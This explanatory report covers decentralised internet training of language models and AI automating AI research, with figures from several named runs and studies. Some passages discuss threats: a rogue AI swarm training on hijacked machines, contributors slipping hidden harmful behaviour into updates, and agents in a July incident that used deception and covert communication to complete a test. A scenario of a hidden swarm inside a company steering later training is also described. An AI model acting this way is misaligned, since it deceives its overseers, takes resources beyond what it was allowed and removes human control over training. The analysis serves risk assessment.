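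A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight. A full set of changes is the same size, because it has one number for each weight. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) puts the fastest links between data-centre servers at about 3.2 terabits a second, which is enough to send 140 GB in about a third of a second. A good home connection, at 100 megabits a second (Mbit/s), would take 3.1 hours. At that speed, sending the changes for a million updates would take more than 350 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 5,000 years in a similar estimate for a model with 671 billion weights and uploads at 60 Mbit/s.

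Ordinary training also stops whenever one machine does. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 H100 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could replace a broken machine and restart from a saved copy, but on a network where someone drops out every few minutes, constant restarts would leave little time for training.

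### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Low-communication training lets distant computers work alone for longer and exchange updates only occasionally. One influential method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) described in *DiLoCo*. It divides the machines into groups called workers. A worker can be a single machine or a whole cluster, and each round of training has four steps:

1. Every worker starts with the same shared weights.
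2. Each worker trains its own copy on its own share of the text for many steps, typically 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the shared ones, and the group averages the differences.
4. The group uses this average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

The last two steps are, for k workers,

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

θ ← θ − αΔ

where θ stands for the shared weights, θᵢ for worker i's weights after its local training, and α for the size of the outer update. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, one worker moves it to 0.90 and another moves it to 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07, so with α = 1 the new shared value is 0.93. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which means that each outer update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

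Douillard and colleagues measured the results by perplexity (e^L, where L is the average loss per token), for which lower is better. With eight workers and a model of 150 million weights, DiLoCo reached 15.02 while communicating 500 times less than ordinary training, which reached 15.30 with the same amount of text and computing. But the largest model they tried had only 400 million weights, and extra workers soon stopped helping much. Going from 8 workers to 64 used eight times as much computing and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

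In the 70-billion-weight example, DiLoCo would cut the number of exchanges from a million to 2,000. At 3.1 hours each, those 2,000 would still take about 260 days, so the machines also need to send less data each time.

### Smaller updates, missing machines and untrusted contributors

Covenant AI, a company that trains models through a blockchain network, uses a version of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B*, a contributor sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and rounds each to 2 bits. The contributor's machine stores most of what it left out and adds it to the next round, so small changes that repeatedly go in the same direction are eventually sent. The resulting update is 146 times smaller than one at 32 bits per weight. The update in the example shrinks to about 1.9 GB, which takes two and a half minutes to send at 100 Mbit/s.

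Compression doesn't help a machine that has too little memory to hold the model, so Pluralis Research, another company, splits the model by layers across machines. During training, the machines pass intermediate results forward and corrections back. Avraham and colleagues made these messages about 100 times smaller by restricting the patterns they can contain. Machines with the same layers average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, without pausing training, so they average each weight once every 400 steps.

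These systems also have to keep working when computers drop out. Prime Intellect, the company behind the INTELLECT models, wrote software that removes a server from the group if it sends no signal for six seconds. This worked when servers left one at a time, but when 4 of 12 disappeared together, the team went back to a saved copy. Pluralis's later network also lost many contributors at once, but its model recovered within a few thousand training steps without intervention.

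An open network may also attract people who want payment for fake work. In Covenant's system, a validator tests some contributions by applying them to the model and measuring whether its predictions improve. The validator also checks that the improvement is larger on the text assigned to the contributor than on other text, which makes it harder to copy someone else's work. The system scales down unusually large changes so one contributor can't dominate the average. These checks are good at catching useless work, but someone could still submit changes that improve the predictions and also train the model to have a hidden harmful behavior.

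### The models trained so far

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens in late 2024. The training took 42 days and used up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100 GPUs, on three continents. When the servers were spread around the world, they typically trained independently for 38 minutes and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates.

INTELLECT-1 was decent for its size but not as good as the best comparable models. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Meta's first Llama model with 13 billion weights, which was trained centrally on the same amount of text, scored 46.9%. INTELLECT-1 beat several other centrally trained models, including Falcon-7B, which scored 26.2%.

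Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was much larger. Its contributors trained its 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. On average, about 17 contributors took part at once, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 scored higher on a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions, with 84.3% to Covenant's 80.6%.

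That is a good result, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training text could explain why Covenant-72B matched it with less. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

The contributors' internet connections were probably also faster than reported. Lidin and colleagues report that contributors exchanged updates for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, with uploads limited to 110 Mbit/s and downloads to 500 Mbit/s. But at that speed, uploading a compressed update for this model, about 2 GB, would take nearly two and a half minutes, and each contributor also had to download everyone else's. The reported times would be possible if the limits applied to each of a contributor's eight chips, or if the speeds were in megabytes per second rather than megabits.

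Pluralis-8B is a better test of smaller machines. In May and June 2026, Pluralis and volunteers trained this 8.6-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, a total of 330 outside machines took part, most with gaming or workstation graphics cards, though only about 60 ran at a time. The network processed 63% as much text per unit of computing capacity as a cluster of H100s.

Its loss was only slightly higher than that of a model trained centrally for comparison. However, the central model used the same compression, and its training stopped less than halfway through. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression reduced quality. The volunteers' machines also had far more memory than ordinary home computers. Each needed at least 80 GB of main memory, and the median machine had 504 GB.

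In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an attempt by the company Macrocosmos to train a still larger model. The company split the model's 100 billion weights across 48 A100s, an older data-centre chip, at five sites in the United States. The system ran about 65% as fast as one with all its chips in the same place. Macrocosmos stopped after two days to save money, when the model had trained on only 1.1 billion tokens. At 9,000 tokens a second, it would have needed nearly four years to train on as many tokens as Covenant-72B did.

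0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, over connections of 1 gigabit a second. But in a comparison on its website, the company describes that project as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a working model that anyone can download. 0G Labs began retraining its model in public in March 2026.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Machines at one time | Operations |
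|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 135 B200s on average | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 60 outside machines and 44 of the company's | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

The figure for Pluralis-8B is a measurement, and the other operation counts come from the 6ND rule.

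### A 70-billion-weight model on 20,000 gaming cards

Suppose a swarm used 20,000 gaming cards to train its 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens. This would take 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each card performed an effective 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, the whole network would perform 8 × 10¹⁷, and training would take about 91 days.

In practice the training would take longer. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.1 terabytes for this model, so one copy would need at least 47 cards of 24 GB. The swarm's cards would form about 425 groups, each training its own copy. In results cited by Epoch AI, going from one worker to eight had the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. If that trend continued to 425 groups, the swarm would need about 3.3 times as much computing to reach the same quality, and the 91 days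 would become about ten months. This is a rough estimate, because none of these runs had close to 425 copies.

The network would also be much larger than any so far. Pluralis reports that an earlier run, for a model with 7.5 billion weights, used more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards in total. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues give imply that Covenant's network ran at only about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, even with all 20 places filled, so the swarm would need about ten times that speed. Epoch AI's estimate for Covenant's network was 9 × 10¹⁷, slightly faster than the network in the example, but the batch sizes and timings don't support it.

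The finished model would be well behind the leading ones. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) notes that Meta also used 15 trillion tokens to train Llama 3 405B. That model, released in 2024, took nearly six times as many operations to train as the example. Epoch AI estimated that the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much computing as the largest internet-trained ones. That suggests roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which would take the 20,000 cards 24 years. Today's leading models have probably used several times more, if recent growth has continued.

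But internet training has been catching up. Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading companies' runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would be as large as the companies' in about five and a half years. Epoch AI also estimated that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak (2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network with as much spent on equipment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could manage a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

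Epoch AI concluded that limited bandwidth probably wouldn't stop much larger runs, but that these projects were unlikely to gather enough computers to reach the frontier before 2030. The 2026 runs give no reason to expect them to get there sooner, since even the largest in the table, Covenant-72B, falls within the range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ that Epoch AI gave in December 2025 for the biggest runs.

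The large AI companies may also spread their training over several places, in their case to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could divide a run needing 10 gigawatts among a dozen sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this separately from training by a community over the internet. The difference matters here because a company can lay fast cables between its data centres and keep unreliable machines out, which a swarm on other people's computers can't do.

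### Improving a model that already exists

A swarm could download an open-weight model and continue training it. That model would probably be better than anything the swarm could train from scratch. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely, especially suits scattered machines.

Most of the work in reinforcement learning can be inference, which needs less memory than training and no contact between machines. If a machine goes offline, the swarm loses only that machine's unfinished attempts. The machines can use slightly outdated weights, because an older version of the model can still find correct solutions to learn from.

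Prime Intellect trained the model INTELLECT-2 partly on volunteers' computers (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). It started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning. For each batch, the volunteers' computers wrote 16 answers to each of 256 maths and programming problems, and a program marked them. A central cluster then adjusted the weights to favour the better answers and sent out the new version. Sending the 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average, but the volunteers' computers kept working in the meantime. They did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster.

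The system required a digital fingerprint of the calculations behind each answer, to stop contributors from using a model that needed less computing power. Trusted machines recalculated a sample of these fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the contributors had generated the answers, because a model can process a finished text all at once but must write a new one token by token.

The communication worked well, but the model improved only slightly. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and its score on a programming test rose from 66.1% to 67.8%. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The researchers thought a different starting model or better training problems would have produced larger gains. In preliminary experiments, training eventually became unstable and the model collapsed. QwQ-32B became unstable sooner than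 a related model, and the researchers suspected its earlier reinforcement learning was the reason. If they are right, each round of training might be harder than the last for a swarm that kept improving the same model.

A swarm could reduce the traffic by training a small add-on to the weights, as *SIA* did. At 100 Mbit/s, Prime Intellect's 62 GB would take about 83 minutes to send, and an add-on one-hundredth of that size would take about 50 seconds.

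Contributors can also take turns training a model, so that their updates never need to be combined. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition from June to August 2026 in which anyone could download the current best model, train it however they liked and submit the result. The new version replaced the old one only if it predicted a fresh sample of text better by a clear margin. Of the 2,163 contests, 203 produced a new winner. The best version scored 75.3% on MMLU with 8.6 billion weights, while Covenant-72B scored 67.1% with more than eight times as many.

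This relay needs hardly any communication, so it would suit a swarm whose members each had one good server. The comparison with Covenant-72B is less informative than it looks, because Dendrite Holdings doesn't say what the training data was or whether anyone checked it for test questions. The contestants could choose their own methods and data, so the result also doesn't show how well a swarm would do without people making those choices.

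### The people behind the networks

People organised and paid for all these networks. Thirty sponsors provided the servers for INTELLECT-1. Covenant's network rewards contributors for useful work. Validators judge the contributions and assign the rewards, but they must first put up their own cryptocurrency tokens, according to Templar, the project that runs the network's training. Those people also chose to take part and kept their machines running.

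Even the most open network depended on one company, Pluralis, which ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on its own machines. Those machines made up about 30% of the network's computing power. Pluralis also ran the machines that did the averaging and a central service that decided who could join and which layers they would hold. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party held the full weights during training, but Pluralis could still refuse to renew a contributor's access.

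A swarm might be able to copy this arrangement with stolen machines, because the network tolerated a lot of turnover. In about five weeks, contributors left 607 times from a pool of about 60, or roughly 1.2% of the pool an hour. Internet providers cleaned up Mirai more slowly, at 0.75% an hour. But a replacement needed about 500 training steps, or eight hours, to catch up before it could contribute fully, and Pluralis always had volunteers waiting to join. The swarm would need a steady supply of powerful machines to hijack, and a few reliable ones to take the place of Pluralis's own.

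## AI that builds its successors, and what still depends on people

The people behind networks such as Covenant's supplied the computers, designed the models, chose the training text and judged the results. Their role supports the main objection to the idea that a swarm could improve itself. A swarm might spread, hack and even prove theorems, but those abilities would come from the work of researchers at a company. If it lost access to that work, it would be stuck with the model it had when it left the company. The companies' models would keep improving, including the ones that defend networks against it.

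Sceptics also doubt that better research tools will become independent researchers. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said the growing share of code written by AI suggests the technology is helpful, but he didn't see a game changer. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate, but in their own accounts they concede much of the sceptics' objection.

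### Who does each part of the research

AI research consists of several jobs, and AI has taken over some of them much faster than others.

| Job | Who does it at the leading companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Mostly people |
| Designing experiments | People and AI, with AI strongest on small, well-defined problems |
| Writing code | Mostly AI |
| Supplying computing and data | Companies, with AI helping to prepare the data |
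| Judging results | People, with AI doing much of the first checking |
| Approving large training runs | People |

Coding has changed the most. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The agents still needed supervision. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

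Agents can also design experiments if someone gives them a clear problem. In a trial that Anthropic published in April, agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents designed every experiment they ran and closed 97% of the gap. But they worked a total of 800 hours, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a week, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

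Choosing the problem is still mainly a human job. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The estimated rate for another human researcher was 77%, and guessing would give 50%. This is evidence of a gap in judgement, though the test measured agreement with experts, not whether the proposals would have worked.

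The evidence on judging results is mixed. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended preferred the first Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore seems more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher.

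People also make the final decisions. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In September it announced an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, though that system would also work under human supervision.

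### TasteVal's test of experimental judgement

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design experiments and draw conclusions, separately from how well they code. They gave 20 models eight new AI research problems, such as choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts.

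The eight tasks are secret so that models can't train on them, but a similar task that wasn't used is public. In it, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small model. The score is the model's average loss on well-written text in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later ideas.

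The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs the experiment on one H100 chip and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about their field, then worked with the same coding agent and limits as the models. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models to beat. Each model attempted each task six times.

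The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed

for the same score. If the expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match an expert's 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the results varied so much from task to task. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

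Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled every 14.6 months, and that pace hasn't sped up. Models are therefore reaching good answers much sooner, but the best answers they can find are improving more slowly.

None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. Most of the better ones combined or modified known methods. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed one. The results therefore don't support the view that people have the ideas and AI does the routine work. A week's work on a narrow problem rarely calls for a breakthrough, so TasteVal can't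 measure whether people or AI are more likely to make one.

The best experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether an improvement was real. Early on, they measured how much the results varied by chance, and they later ignored any gain smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

TasteVal does not test the choice of research problem. Its tasks have clear scores, usually available in less than ten minutes, and need only one chip. Research on leading models uses far more chips, and the researchers often have to invent their own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely, and the experts never tried this harder version.

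The experts also had to design and interpret their experiments without AI, which isn't how people at AI companies now work. Opus 5.5 beat experts who had only a coding assistant, but it might not beat an expert who could also discuss ideas with Opus 5.5. Still, the result is strong evidence that AI can do more than write code for experiments that people have designed.

### How the remaining human steps limit the speed

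Even if people do only a small part of the work, they can hold up the rest. Suppose a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the remainder takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

a result that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Take a project that used to last 100 days. If AI does nine-tenths of the work 20 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 4.5. The other 10 days are unchanged, so the project takes 14.5 days and the overall speed-up is about 6.9. People now account for more than two-thirds of the time.

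| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 20 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is 200 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 66.9 |

Making the AI much faster helps little while people still do half the work, but helps a great deal once they do only 1%, so forecasts depend heavily on the last few human steps. Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

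The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. In practice, a researcher can start a second project while agents work on the first. If each project needs 10 days of the researcher's time instead of 100, the researcher can complete ten times as many, even though each one takes 14.5 days. Anthropic similarly replies to the human-dependence objection that progress can speed up even if AI never develops good taste, because people who only set directions can each steer far more work.

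METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic by examining internal data and interviewing staff over 11 weeks. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most detailed outside account of AI's role at a leading company. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly through the help AI gives human researchers rather than advances it makes on its own.

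Staff with access to the best internal model estimated a much larger gain, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Amdahl's law could reconcile the two numbers. If AI makes part of the work 12 times faster but the whole only twice as fast, that part is about 55% of the work. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, though, and if the real gain was fourfold, that part would be about two-thirds of the work.

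Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

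### Limited computing and better experiments

A researcher who thinks 20 times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but the company had also acquired much more computing power since 2025, so it is hard to say how much agents contributed to the increase.

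One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. A multiplier of 2 on TasteVal has the same effect as a chip that runs twice as fast. Models can also save chip time by thinking for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it began to predict them and to set conditions for stopping experiments that were going badly. Its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4 and its total cost by 53%, though the improvement could have been due to chance.

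Whether savings like these could keep progress accelerating is a question for economists. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. They start from a model of innovation in which the growth rate of this efficiency, A, is proportional to

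E^λ / A^β

where E is research effort, λ is how much extra effort helps, and β is how quickly new improvements become harder to find. In most industries β is well above zero, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. AI could change this, because each improvement in AI also increases the research effort available. Progress would accelerate without further help if effort grew fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

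Their threshold uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Jaffe and Sherburn's account of the work, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 17% to meet the threshold, but the estimated effect is about 9%. That estimate leaves out research taste. If the TasteVal trend applied to research at the leading companies, each point would also make experiments about 16% more productive, which could be enough to pass the threshold.

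This result depends on removing people almost completely. Jaffe and Sherburn assumed that AI directed every experiment and that no research money went to human researchers. If a third of the money still went to them, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of Cunningham and colleagues' estimates of the benefit from better researchers. It wouldn't sustain itself at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, but they show that a modest human share could be enough to turn a runaway loop into steady progress.

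METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it wasn't confident in its final assessment.

### Human skill and human permission

The objection combines two kinds of dependence on people. AI still needs human skill to choose problems and recognise good answers, but it needs less of this every few months. It also needs people's permission to use the data centres, chips and electricity they own. Better research judgement does little to remove that need, because even a swarm of excellent researchers could not run experiments without access to a data centre.

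AI progress depends heavily on physical resources. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, company spending on chips grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms do about three times as much with the same computing. Together these trends multiply effective computing by about ten a year. A swarm with a fixed set of machines would gain only from better algorithms, so after three years it could do about 27 times as much, while companies on the full trend could do about 1,000 times as much. To keep up, the swarm's own research would have to produce yearly gains in algorithms more than three times as large as everyone else's, without any of its discoveries leaking back to the companies.

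People can also restrict this work, as OpenAI did after the July attack. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service that its researchers used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Over the following week, researchers' use of computing for Astra-class models in these workloads fell by a further 59%.

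But they moved most of that computing to other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. A company can therefore stop work on one dangerous model without slowing its research much. The company's control also depends on knowing what its computers are doing. In July, OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own agents.

### A swarm inside an AI company

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July incident, thinks a swarm might not need to leave the company. It could keep running in the company's data centre without the staff knowing, while the company went on buying chips and training better models. Newer models might join the swarm and make it more capable. If staff then handed more of the research over to AI, the swarm could eventually influence how the company trained later models.

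In August 2026, Cotra expected the leading agents to be able to start such a hidden operation within about six months. The forecast covered only the start of the operation, not a full takeover. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal version.

If Cotra is right, the swarm's dependence on human research and hardware would protect people much less than it seems to. The swarm would count as ownerless even while running on the company's computers. It wouldn't have to earn money, find chips or train a model over slow connections, because the company would provide the money, chips and training for its own reasons.

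Cotra acknowledges that the July agents were trying to pass a test, not to stay hidden from people for months, so their behaviour is weak evidence that agents would try to hide for that long. A more ordinary explanation is that they pursued their task too hard and used communication and deception as ways to complete it. Companies can also prevent some incidents by running tests on machines that aren't connected to anything else.

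A swarm in one company's data centre would also not meet the condition of being on many machines. OpenAI shut down nearly all work with the main July model within days of identifying its agents as the attackers. Computing power is scarce inside these companies too, so people have a reason to ask what is using it. But OpenAI's slow response to the message board suggests they don't always ask in time.

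The later stages are much more speculative than the beginning because they require the staff to miss the problem through several generations of models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

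### Amodei's proposed speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal limit on how quickly AI could help build its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. He thinks today's AI can't do this but may be able to soon.

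Under Amodei's proposal, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to develop more capable ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı* (2026) reports narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing. Amodei compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would keep the cycle from speeding up out of control and give people time to study each model before it worked on the next.

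The wait limits how many times a year the cycle can repeat. Even if AI could design and train a successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait of its own, which would allow 26. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so a 90-day rule would have kept each of them out of most of the work on the next. Older models could still have helped, so research would have slowed but not stopped.

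Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Like Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a slower pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, wrote that the proposal would give the regulator too much power and let established companies write rules that keep out competitors. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thought slowing down was not enough. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed such a ban in a bill.

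Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a few 90-day waits could erase that lead if Chinese companies didn't also wait. He therefore wants the United States to combine the rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment.

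A waiting period can work because only a few companies train leading models, and they use large data centres that governments can find. It would have no direct effect on a swarm that had already left those data centres. It would help against a hidden swarm of the kind Cotra describes only if people used the extra time to look for one. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed in September could help with the search.
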